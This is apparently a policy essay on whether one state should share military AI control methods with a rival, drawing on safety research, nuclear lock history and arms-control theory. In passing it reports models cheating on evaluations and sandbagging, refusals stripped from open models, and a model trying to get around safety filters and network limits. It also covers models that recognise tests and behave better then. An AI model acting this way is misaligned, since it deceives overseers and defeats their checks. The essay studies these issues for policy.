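| Evaluation | Which failures to look for | Some, if A explains how to get the best performance | When A's boats fail, if A shares results |

Training to stay within scope has the best balance. It teaches a system to refrain from some actions, and may even lower its test scores. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have a skill it lacks, so a model that follows the rules may score lower. B's admirals may still respond by deploying more boats, as they might with any method that works.

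A should be slowest to share methods for making systems robust to deception. A does not want a criminal group to trick B's boats into attacking a tanker in peacetime, but in war it would want to trick them itself, with decoys or false signals. The training material is also sensitive. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes a way of protecting software agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The method generates attacks and trains agents to resist them, so anyone who receives the training data also receives a collection of attacks. The paper also finds that success in attacking does not guarantee a better defence. If the same is true of drones, A could perhaps withhold its most effective tricks without weakening B's defences much.

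Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is less directly useful for building weapons. Researchers can use it to look for signs that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. AISI found that probes of internal activity worked well on small models, even on hard tasks, but became less accurate on a larger model doing more complex work. B could use such a probe to investigate why one of its boats crossed a boundary, and could just as easily use it to investigate why a boat turned back from a target. But B would need A's trained model to study A's boats this way.

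Evaluation can improve a system without any further training. AISI spent two weeks refining the instructions and tools around a leading model, and its success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With AISI's best set-up, a model could reach a 25 percent success rate using about 13 percent of the tokens (units of text) it had needed before. Bucknall and colleagues note that asking a model to "think step by step" was useful for testing and also made models better at many tasks.

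A can avoid much of this by exchanging ways to test the controls around a weapon rather than ways to test the weapon itself. Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluating supervision systems is less likely to advance a rival than evaluating the models those systems supervise. For instance, A could teach B how to check that a power-cutting circuit still works under jamming without making B's boats better at finding targets.

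### Do more capable systems become safer anyway?

If more capable models were automatically safer, a state would have little reason to ask how to share safety methods without sharing capabilities. It could simply wait for its rival's technology to improve. Ren and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 2024. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation between models. They then compared the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

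Many safety tests measure much the same thing as capability tests. Scores correlated with capability at 0.79 for MT-Bench, which grades conversations by standards close to human preferences, 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for one on common misconceptions. Scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate with each other at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A navy could similarly ask for help with "alignment" when it wants a better planner.

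Other tests gave the opposite result, with more capable models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The correlation between capability and avoiding this was −0.67. Ren and colleagues suggest that more capable models tend to know better what is right but may not be more likely to do it, though they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring. For example, an autonomous boat might describe its patrol zone correctly when tested and still leave it during a chase.

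Calibration means knowing how likely one is to be wrong, which a drone needs in order to recognise when to call an operator. How closely calibration tracks accuracy depends on how it is measured. The correlation was 0.96 on one common measure but only 0.20 on another. The first measure also rewards accuracy, so a model can score well on it just by being right more often.

Newer studies, mainly of software agents, mostly find a weak link between capability and safe behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with more knowledge completed more ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were somewhat less likely to avoid blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge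 and avoiding these harms was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. The difference could be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues treat their results as exploratory. *ELBench* (2026), a test of models for education, found a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability, but it covered nine models, too few to rule out chance. Models developed in China had the highest safety scores on this test, so an American lead in capability need not mean a lead on every measure of safety.

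Resistance to attack follows a similar pattern. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition to break AI agents' defences and finds little or no consistent link between robustness and capability. AISI calculated from the same competition's data that capability accounted for about 10 percent of the differences in robustness, so the two results are not independent. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where models scored higher on a general knowledge test (−0.47). The link almost vanished (−0.03) after the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages, but that adjustment leaves open whether the more capable models were safer overall.

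Developers' effort on safety seems to matter more than capability. AISI thinks the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much its developer invests in them. Wang and colleagues also found large differences between developers whose models had similar capability scores. This gives A evidence that B's boats will not necessarily become more obedient as they become more capable, which strengthens the case for helping B. It also suggests that engineers can work on control separately from capability.

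But these correlations compare different models, so they do not measure spillover, which here means what happens to pursuit when B applies one method to one kind of boat. A could find out by training two copies of its own boat, one with the method and one without, and testing how often each strays and how often it succeeds in pursuit. If straying falls by half and pursuit hardly changes, the method is a good candidate for sharing. If both improve a lot, sharing the method would also make B's boats more effective weapons.

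The result may depend on why the boats stray. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into bias, which the model repeats consistently, such as always undervaluing a time limit, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. In the paper's experiments, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer models spent reasoning or acting. Larger models in one family made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions the share from variance stayed the same or rose, although that trend was noisy.

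A's engineers can correct a consistent mistake about a time limit without changing much else. Random mistakes are harder to correct separately, because the obvious remedies make a system more consistent at everything. In the experiments, combining several attempts at the same problem reduced variance. The same approach might keep B's boats from straying across a boundary, but it might also help them hit their targets more often. Control and capability may therefore become harder to separate as missions become longer and more complicated.

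### Sharing a method for staying inside a patrol zone

How much A gives away also depends on the form in which it shares a method. Suppose A trains its boats in simulation. A boat gains 10 points for driving off an intruder and loses 4 for crossing the boundary of its patrol zone. Chasing an intruder across the boundary raises the boat's expected score whenever it increases the chance of success by more than 40 percentage points, so the boat learns to do it. A's engineers raise the penalty to 12 points. Crossing now always lowers the expected score, because driving off the intruder gains only 10. The engineers also add many encounters in which the intruder flees across the boundary, because a boat may not behave as intended in situations it has not practised.

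A can explain this idea to B in a few sentences, and B may gain much of the benefit if its engineers have set their own penalty too low. B's boats become no better at pursuit and will even let some intruders escape. B also learns little about A's boats that it could not observe at sea.

B learns more from the **tests**, unless A describes only the kinds it runs and keeps the encounters themselves secret, as in a limited exchange. If A hands over the encounters, B can use them to practise pursuit. B might also notice that A never tests a boat with two intruders fleeing in opposite directions, and try that at sea.

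The **training data** shows how the boats avoid crossing the boundary, but every recorded chase also shows how a boat tracked and intercepted a vessel. B could remove the boundary penalty and train its boats on the rest, which would make them better at interception but no less likely to cross the boundary. Simulated encounters with a generic boat would reveal less than real recordings, but they would also help B less if its own boats handle differently.

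If A shares the **trained model**, B gets A's skill in pursuit ready to use and may be able to remove the restraint easily. AISI has found that basic techniques can cheaply strip refusals from models whose trained parameters anyone can download, and that their developers cannot repair them afterwards. Refusing a harmful request differs from stopping at a boundary, but in both cases developers have trained a restriction into a system that has the underlying skill. B could also practise against its copy until it found a trick that worked on A's whole fleet.

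For this method, A can share the idea and the kinds of test with little risk. Also sharing the data and the model would help B much more to build weapons and attack A's weapons, but only a little more with control.

### What B can already read

Much of the general knowledge about alignment methods is already public. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method and the recipes behind InstructGPT and R1, so A would keep nothing secret by refusing to explain RLHF to B. Other researchers publish attacks on AI agents along with ways to resist them. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-write AI safety papers with Americans, and it has kept that place, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

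By the same reasoning, explaining RLHF would add little to B's control of its boats. A could help more by telling B which published methods work. Suppose there are ten methods, only one works on boats, and each takes B three months to try. Testing them one after another would take 16.5 months on average. If A names the right one, B needs only three months, which saves more than a year on average. The method is already public, but naming it may reveal which one A uses. If several methods work, A can hide its choice by naming all of them.

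A could also tell B which methods failed. Researchers have less reason to publish failures than successes, and navies have even less. A warning that a popular method works in simulation but fails in heavy seas might stop B from deploying unsafe boats. Sharing it is safest for A if A has already abandoned the method, because otherwise the warning reveals a weakness in A's own fleet.

Published studies mostly test chat models and software agents, so they leave out much of what a navy needs to know. They do not cover how to turn classified rules of engagement into a training reward, how a particular boat behaves when jamming makes it lose track of its position, or which tricks an enemy navy is likely to try. Navies usually keep such details secret, along with their failure rates and the minimum standards their boats must meet. Some of this knowledge could help B's engineers more than anything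 in print, but much of it could also help B defeat A's boats.

Secrecy therefore does little to protect general alignment methods, but it does a lot to protect the details of how A applies them to its own weapons. A can refer B to published work and briefly say what succeeded or failed, though the law may treat advice to a foreign navy differently from a public paper with the same content.

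## What the transfer of nuclear safety devices shows

The United States has previously had to decide how much to tell a rival about controlling weapons. In the early 1960s, it described its nuclear locks, called permissive action links (PALs), to the Soviet Union. It later refused to help China and Pakistan with PALs, but worked with Russia for more than a decade on keeping warheads safe. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes much of the difference to how complicated the technology was and how much engineers on the two sides trusted each other.

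### From a coded switch to part of the warhead

An early PAL was an electromechanical switch with a single four-digit code, which engineers could add to a weapon they had already designed. The principle was easy to explain: put a coded switch in the arming circuit and keep the code at headquarters. The device's limits were also obvious. A thief who tried one of the 10,000 possible codes every five seconds would get through them all in about 14 hours. A thief who understood the wiring might not need the code if he could reach the circuit beyond the switch.

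Later PALs use longer codes and shut the weapon down after a few wrong guesses. Designers also build the lock deep into the warhead. One weapons designer compared bypassing it to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end (quoted in Bellovin, 2004). An intruder would have to take the weapon apart, which would probably ruin it.

An engineer helping another country build a lock of this kind has to know how that country's warhead is wired, and would find it hard to give useful advice without revealing something about American warheads. Helping with the early switch required neither that knowledge nor that disclosure.

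### Whom the United States helped

President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The idea also reached Soviet scientists less formally, in Chicago and at a meeting of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The proceedings of the September 1963 meeting in Dubrovnik, Pugwash (1963), list three Americans and three Soviets on the committee that ran the conferences.

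The United States took the initiative because it wanted to reduce the danger of a Soviet officer using a nuclear weapon without orders. It shared only the principle behind its weapon locks and left Soviet engineers to design their own.

France received more help. From the early 1970s, American scientists secretly advised the French nuclear programme on both locks and the weapons themselves. To avoid handing over designs, they listened to what the French planned and told them whether they were on the right track. France was an ally, so its case is weak evidence about helping rivals, but it is a useful comparison for the other cases.

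Cooperation with Russia began before the Cold War ended. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They wanted to compare methods of checking a treaty limit on the size of tests. Weapons scientists who had spent their careers working against each other had to plan the two experiments together.

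*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) lists the dangers after the Soviet Union collapsed: widely dispersed warheads, large stocks of poorly secured nuclear material and weapons scientists without enough work. Russia needed help, and the United States had good reason to give it. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which Ding follows until 2007. The agreement let their engineers discuss how to prevent accidents with warheads, keep unauthorised people away from them and, later, verify that an object is a warhead.

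China also asked the United States for PALs but never received them. Ding's case study covers 1990 to 1999 and includes nine American visits to Chinese nuclear facilities. The visits ended after the Cox Report of 1999.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon, and they considered sharing permissive action links (PALs), coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. They decided against it and paid for training and security equipment instead. Ding's case study ends in 2003.

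### Ideas and tacit knowledge

In Ding's theory, a state can build a simple safety device on its own once it has heard the principle. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers pass on by working together, and that requires them to trust each other. Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* quotes his claim that "robust technical cooperation is crucial" to building that trust.

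Trust matters to both sides. An American engineer has to judge mid-conversation what he can say without giving away a secret, which is easier when he has learned to interpret his foreign counterpart's questions. The counterpart has to describe his own warhead in enough detail for the advice to fit it.

The theory accounts for all four of Ding's cases. The Soviet Union could use the idea of a coded switch without help from American engineers. By the 1990s the most advanced PALs were part of the warhead. Russia's engineers had built up enough trust with the Americans to discuss technology that complex, but China's and Pakistan's engineers had not.

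It is less clear why China and Pakistan couldn't have settled for the old switch. McNaughton had described it in public thirty years earlier, so neither country needed permission to copy it, and even a crude lock would have been better than none. Presumably both wanted a lock that was harder to defeat. If so, they were refused something different from what the Soviet Union received.

### China's requests and the Cox Report

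Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and championed its exchanges with Russia and China. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes a Chinese request for PALs in 1982, eight years before Ding's case begins. Harold Agnew, who had left Los Alamos by then, was visiting the Lop Nur test site as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with the locks, and he took the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

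Few American and Chinese weapons engineers knew each other in 1982, so the refusal fits Ding's theory. But the officials gave a legal reason, and nothing in Hecker's account suggests they considered whether the engineers could have worked together.

By 1994 the engineers knew each other much better. Hecker and four colleagues spent a week that October at China's weapons laboratories in Mianyang and Beijing, and found their hosts candid and eager to collaborate. The Americans had already concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe, because the designs offered little protection. For example, an accident that set off the explosive in a Chinese warhead at a single point could apparently cause a nuclear explosion. The Chinese scientists were particularly interested in working on such problems with the Americans, and Hecker recommended that the United States agree.

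Washington limited the programme to nonproliferation and to guarding and accounting for nuclear material. A committee drawn from six government bodies oversaw every contact, mainly because officials feared Chinese espionage and Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker writes that his laboratory lost its close ties with China's weapons scientists as a result. He had hoped that joint work in less sensitive fields would build the trust needed to cooperate on warhead safety. By his account, he was trying to start the process Ding describes, and the American government stopped it early on.

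The officials' suspicion had some basis. During the week Hecker's group was in Mianyang, his hosts' organisation carried out a nuclear test at Lop Nur without his knowledge. The Chinese had told the Americans they wanted a few more tests to make their warheads safer. But Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard which found that this test served to prove the principles of a more advanced generation of warheads. China claimed to have demonstrated a safer type of explosive only in July 1996. The hosts may still have been telling the truth, since the test series made Chinese warheads safer as well as lighter and smaller. Engineers have sometimes pursued safety and capability in the same experiments, even in nuclear weapons.

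The Cox Report ended the exchanges. In 1998, a US House committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating American satellite companies, then widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. It concluded that China had stolen design information about the most advanced American warheads. The resulting scandal centred on Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist whom the government held in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

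Scholars at Stanford found that the report got important facts wrong and drew unwarranted conclusions. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah did confirm that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and thought this had probably sped up parts of China's programme. But it judged that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it urged the government to consider how scientific contacts could improve safety. Hecker says that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. Unlike the Jeremiah panel, he has a stake in the matter, because he ran the laboratory during much of the period in question.

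Starting in 2004, Los Alamos tried to revive the programme. China had formally suspended contact, and General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw its nuclear weapons research, set two conditions for resuming. The Americans had to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and that it had benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who headed the agency responsible for the American laboratories, could get his government to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Qian would not give way, partly because the Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists at home, where even their own relatives came to believe that their achievements were stolen.

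Relations between the two governments were unusually good at the time. In 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell called them the best since President Nixon's first visit. Scientists on both sides also wanted to resume the work, but their willingness and the good relations were not enough to restart it.

China's weapons laboratories also worked with Russia's, from the early 1990s until at least 2020. In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues guessed that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, but Hecker's later review of Russian sources found that the two countries concentrated on weapons science and did little on safety. If the guess was right, the United States kept very little from China by refusing to help, and lost a chance to learn about Chinese warheads.

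### Motive, law and politics

Other explanations also fit Ding's four cases. The table adds France as a fifth case and sets out trust between engineers and relations between governments, the two explanations that are hardest to separate.

| Recipient | Technology | Contact between weapons engineers | Relations between governments | Did the help go through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple | A few conferences | Hostile | Yes, as an idea |
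| France, from the early 1970s | Complex | Direct but secret | Allied | Yes |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Close | Cooperative | Yes |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Growing, then broken off | Wary | No |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Cooperative after 2001, with little trust | No |

In the four cases of complex technology, engineers had close contact where their governments trusted each other, so political trust predicts the outcomes as well as Ding's theory does. The Soviet case, the only one involving a simple device, is also the only one that political trust alone would not have predicted, because the help went through even though the two governments were enemies.

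The United States had a strong motive to help the Soviet Union, since the missile crisis had just shown how close a nuclear war could be. The Soviet collapse gave it an equally strong motive in the 1990s. The United States was also alarmed about Pakistan's weapons after 2001, but Pakistan still got no locks. In that case, American policymakers also had a motive to refuse, because they had the worry about Pakistan's readiness that RAND describes.

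The law explains less about whom the United States helped than officials claimed. France and China had both tested nuclear weapons before 1967, which makes them nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and both stayed outside the treaty until 1992. Yet the United States helped France, while US officials told Agnew that the treaty ruled out helping China. The treaty seems to have given officials a reason to refuse a country they already distrusted. The legal argument is stronger for Pakistan, because the treaty doesn't recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state.

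Politics decided which engineers could meet and what they could discuss. The US government let American laboratories deal fairly freely with Russia's but closely supervised their contacts with China's. Hecker gives another reason for the difference. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests to America's 1,054, so the Russians and Americans worked as peers. China had conducted only about 45 and had far more to learn from the Americans than it could teach them.

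The most plausible explanation combines politics with Ding's theory. Governments decide whether engineers may work together, and trust affects how much the engineers can then pass on. The joint tests of 1988 are some evidence that trust matters in its own right, because they took place while the Soviet Union was still a rival and six years before the warhead agreement. But five cases are too few to show how much each of the four explanations matters, especially since the same country was the giver every time.

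### The fear of a hidden switch

Recipients could refuse as well. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch with which Washington could disable their weapons. The fear was reasonable, because the United States had invented the locks to keep control of its weapons on other countries' soil. Bellovin writes that the original motive was to stop America's own allies from using those weapons. Kennedy's order, transcribed in Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, was titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO".

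To get help with a complex lock, the recipient must either install foreign parts that it can't fully check or show foreign engineers enough of its warhead to get useful advice. Either choice could give the other country a way to disable the recipient's weapons. Receiving only the idea for a lock doesn't carry this risk, because the recipient builds the lock and sets the code itself.

American and Chinese experts later avoided most of this. From 2014 until the pandemic in 2020, researchers at Stanford met Chinese nuclear specialists to work on threats such as a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material. As Brandt and Hecker explain, the organisers assumed that China could by then build any security system it wanted. The two sides therefore worked out what might go wrong and what a security system would need to do, and left each country to build its own. But the exchanges dealt with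 outside dangers, such as terrorists and North Korea, so neither side had to discuss the faults of its own warheads.

### From locks to trained models

For military AI, the closest thing to the early PAL is the power-cutting circuit on a drone boat. State A can explain the circuit to state B without describing how its boats find or follow a target, just as McNaughton could explain the PAL without mentioning a bomb's yield.

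Alignment is more like the later PALs, and is even harder to separate from the weapon. A late PAL is tied into the warhead's wiring but doesn't make the explosion bigger. By contrast, A's engineers train a boat to respect its boundary by adjusting the same model that steers and fights. If B asks why its own boats keep crossing their boundary, A's engineers may need to see B's training rewards and records of its boats' chases, and may have to describe some of A's own rewards and records to explain what to change.

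Software makes one part of the transfer much easier. Soviet engineers who had heard about the coded switch still had to design and manufacture one, whereas B could copy A's training program in minutes. But copying the program would not give B's engineers the skill to use it. Suppose B runs the program and its boats stay inside the boundary in every simulation. An experienced engineer might suspect that the boats have only learned to recognise the simulator, and know how to test for this. Without that experience, B's engineers might trust the simulations and send the boats to sea.

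It is uncertain how much of this skill is tacit. DeepSeek drew on published American research for its R1 model, apparently without direct help from American engineers. This counts against applying Ding's theory directly to AI, although DeepSeek had plenty of experience of its own. DeepSeek could also check R1's answers automatically, whereas no automatic check can establish that a boat will obey its orders in an encounter nobody has anticipated.

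If the skill is tacit, joint work could give away more than either side intends. Hecker argues that China was less interested in the details of American warheads than in how the United States built and ran its weapons research. A country that learns how to do the research can keep making advances after those details are out of date. China later seems to have modelled its programme for maintaining warheads without nuclear tests on the American one. It also set up a graduate school inside its weapons organisation, partly to preserve tacit knowledge, and the school had 1,266 students by the end of 2021. Engineers from B who came to learn about boundaries might likewise go home knowing how A organises its testing, investigates failures and decides when a model is ready, all of which could help B build better weapons.

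Joint work is also slow and easy to interrupt. The State Department authorised the exchanges with China in July 1994, the first big joint demonstration took place in June 1998, and the programme ended the following year. Suppose that cooperation between A and B has a 15 percent chance each year of ending in a scandal. A method that takes one year of joint work then has an 85 percent chance of being transferred, while one that takes five years has a 44 percent chance. Five years may be optimistic for AI, because B will retrain its boats whenever it changes their sensors, missions or orders, and may need A's help each time. An idea, by contrast, needs to be shared only once, so Soviet engineers would have kept their knowledge of the coded switch after any later scandal.

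## What would convince a rival that a military AI is under control

Suppose B has heard A's idea, retrained its boats and announced that they now stay within their orders. A now has to decide whether to believe it. "Our AI is under control" combines four claims, and A could accept some of them while doubting the rest:

1. The AI obeys its own chain of command.
2. It would obey in war as well as in tests.
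3. The system B tested is the one it sends to sea.
4. The system will stay under control after updates.

The second claim is hard to support because B cannot rehearse everything an enemy might do. The third can fail without dishonesty, for example if a dockyard installs an old version of the software. The fourth concerns software that B has not written yet. If A thinks each claim is 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent.

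### Why B's word proves little

B benefits if A believes that B's boats are under control, because A may then keep fewer ships on alert and be more willing to accept B's explanation after an accident. B would therefore say its boats were under control whether or not they were, so A learns almost nothing from the statement. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, makes the general point that someone known to have a reason to bluff cannot credibly reveal private information just by stating it.

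B may also fear that admitting a flaw would invite an attack. If it said that its boats ignore orders under heavy jamming, A could start a war by jamming them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes a similar fear in Britain in the early 1930s. The Admiralty opposed international inspections partly because some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which it considered acceptable only while other countries did not know. Its political head worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". B's silence about failures is therefore poor evidence that it has had none.

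A published rule is slightly more convincing than a private assurance, because B loses face if its boats openly break the rule. B might occasionally even want A to think B's boats are unpredictable, so that A's ships keep their distance.

### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is an action that a state would be unlikely to take if its claim were false, because the action would then cost too much. Quek distinguishes four kinds of cost by when the state pays and whether the amount depends on its later actions.

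When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost, paid whatever happens next. The upkeep is an installment cost, which is also fixed but comes later. Quek estimates it at about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads. A state incurs a tied-hands cost only if it breaks its word, as when a president publicly promises to defend an ally and would be humiliated by backing down. A state pays a reducible cost at the start but can recover it by keeping its word. Many real signals combine several of these costs. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money immediately and makes it harder to back down.

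In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low.

These military examples are mostly about whether a state is willing to fight. To show that it controls its AI, B needs a signal that would cost more if its boats were poorly controlled. An expensive test range would not be enough, because a navy with poorly controlled boats could build one too. B could instead promise to pay $20 million for every unordered attack. In an earlier example, B's 100 drone boats made two unordered attacks a year before B received A's technique and one every two years afterwards. The promise would cost B about $40 million a year if the boats had not improved, but only $10 million if they had.

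In a reducible version, B would deposit money with a neutral bank and get it back after a year without an attack that no one ordered. B's chance of recovering the deposit would be about 61 percent with the improved boats and 13 percent with the old ones.

Either offer would show A what B believes about its boats, but B could be wrong. If B's tests were misleading, it would make the deposit in good faith and lose it. The money would also matter little to a government planning to seize the strait. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* warns that costly signals can confuse some audiences, and that they create tensions between transparency and security. Those tensions are greatest if B opens its boats to inspection.

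### When an inspection reveals too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret and another wants to check that it is not doing so. Inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that the difficulty of meeting both conditions is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

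Let *t* be the chance that inspectors detect cheating. A needs *t* to be at least *t*₁ before it can trust B, and B can safely allow *t* to rise only to *t*₂. An agreement is possible only if

*t*₁ ≤ *t*₂

If *t*₁ is higher, the two states reach no agreement, although both would be better off with one. In the model, they would always reach a deal if inspections revealed only cheating.

Iraq shows how one state can misread another's resistance to inspection. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, because the office responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to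 hide. A could make the same mistake if B refused to open its boats.

The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to inspect each other's intermediate-range missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections at any place and time, but later realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They then devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their military had objected more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect its strength. B's admirals might likewise call something secret because it is embarrassing.

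The cases support the theory fairly well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them. Some earlier scholars instead considered domestic politics the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics are hard to satisfy because the inspections these critics demand would expose too much. The Soviet change of mind suggests that both explanations are partly right, since the generals had an interest in exaggerating part of the danger.

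For military AI, the conflict between transparency and security is likely to be severe, because the same software often both keeps a boat within its orders and controls how it fights. A can avoid this conflict only for things it can see for itself. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships without inspections, since spies could easily see a battleship under construction. A can also watch whether B's boats cross a boundary in peacetime, but it cannot see how they would behave in a war or which software they carry.

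A state may not know whether its own military AI is under control, whereas a government hiding weapons from inspectors knows it has them. A rival therefore needs evidence that the state with the AI is competent as well as honest.

### What each kind of evidence proves and reveals

B could offer five main kinds of safety evidence. None settles all four claims, and the most persuasive kinds tend to reveal the most.

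| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open | What it reveals about strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | What B's commanders want from the boats | Whether the boats comply | Little, apart from limits B has set itself |
| Test results | Obedience in the conditions tested | Behaviour in war, and whether B deployed the same system | When the boats perform well or badly |
| Failure rates in service | Obedience of the deployed boats in peacetime | Behaviour in war and after updates | How many boats B has and how much it uses them |
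| Safety case | All four claims, if the reasoning is sound | Mistaken assumptions and missing evidence | A lot, because B has to explain how the boats work |
| Authorisation records | That an officer approved a particular action | Whether the officer understood it, and what B left out | Who gives orders and how quickly |

Failure rates are valuable because they come from real missions, but rare failures take a long time to measure. If B's boats complete *n* boat-years without an unordered attack, A can be 95 percent confident that the yearly rate per boat is below about 3/*n*. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 0.5 percent would take 600 boat-years without such an attack, or six years for 100 boats. An update that changed how the boats behave would restart the count. Near misses happen more often, so reports of them could provide evidence sooner.

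A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. B might claim in its safety case that no boat will fire outside its patrol zone. B would then explain how the power-cutting circuit works, present tests of it, and describe how it checks that the circuit still works after each software update. A could look for gaps in the argument as well as errors in the results. But B cannot show that the circuit works under jamming without explaining how a boat finds its position when jammed, which A would want to know in a war.

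Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a civilian document that provides some of the same kind of evidence. During internal use, the company's monitoring detected the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses. At that rate, a fleet making 100,000 decisions a day could still make almost ten such attempts daily.

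Anthropic also addresses the third claim, stating that its results come from the final version of the model with safeguards in place unless otherwise noted. Outside testers ran some of the tests, but Anthropic ran most of them, so readers mostly have to take its word for this. The same document reports how well the model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. A company has good reason to publish its product's strengths alongside its safety record, but a navy would want to separate them.

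Authorisation records are the most direct evidence that people are making decisions. B could show A a log of which officer approved each shot and when. But the log would not show whether the officer had examined the target, and B could invent entries or omit a shot that nobody approved. Cryptographic signatures would only make the log harder to alter later. Sharing the log would also reveal how fast B can fight.

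### How much a passed test proves

A test is useful to A only if controlled systems pass it more often than uncontrolled ones. Suppose A starts with even odds that B's boats are under control, and the test passes 95 percent of controlled systems and 40 percent of uncontrolled ones. Out of 200 systems, half of them controlled, 95 controlled and 40 uncontrolled ones would pass. A system that passes therefore has a 95/135, or about 70 percent, chance of being controlled.

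Suppose instead that uncontrolled systems can often recognise a test and behave well during it, so that 80 percent of them pass. The chance that B's system is under control, given that it passed, falls to 95/175, or about 54 percent. A has learned very little, even though B reported the result truthfully and controlled systems pass as often as before.

| Uncontrolled systems that pass | Chance of control after a pass | Chance of control after a failure |
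|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 54% | 20% |

A failed test still tells A a lot in both cases, but B has little reason to report one.

More tests help if their results are independent. With the first set of figures, four passes in a row would raise the chance of control above 95 percent, while the second set would require 18. However, a system that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so even 18 passes might be little more convincing than one.

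B can also weaken the evidence by choosing which results to report. Suppose it runs the original test up to three times and tells A only about a pass. If the attempts are independent, about 78 percent of uncontrolled systems will pass at least once. The chance that a system is under control after a reported pass is then only 56 percent, nearly as low as when systems recognise tests. A should therefore ask B to agree on the test in advance and report every attempt.

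### Systems that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The International AI Safety Report (2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed as a result. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model recognised many alignment tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation", as quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

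A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Britain's AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When testers asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for the older one. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11 percent.

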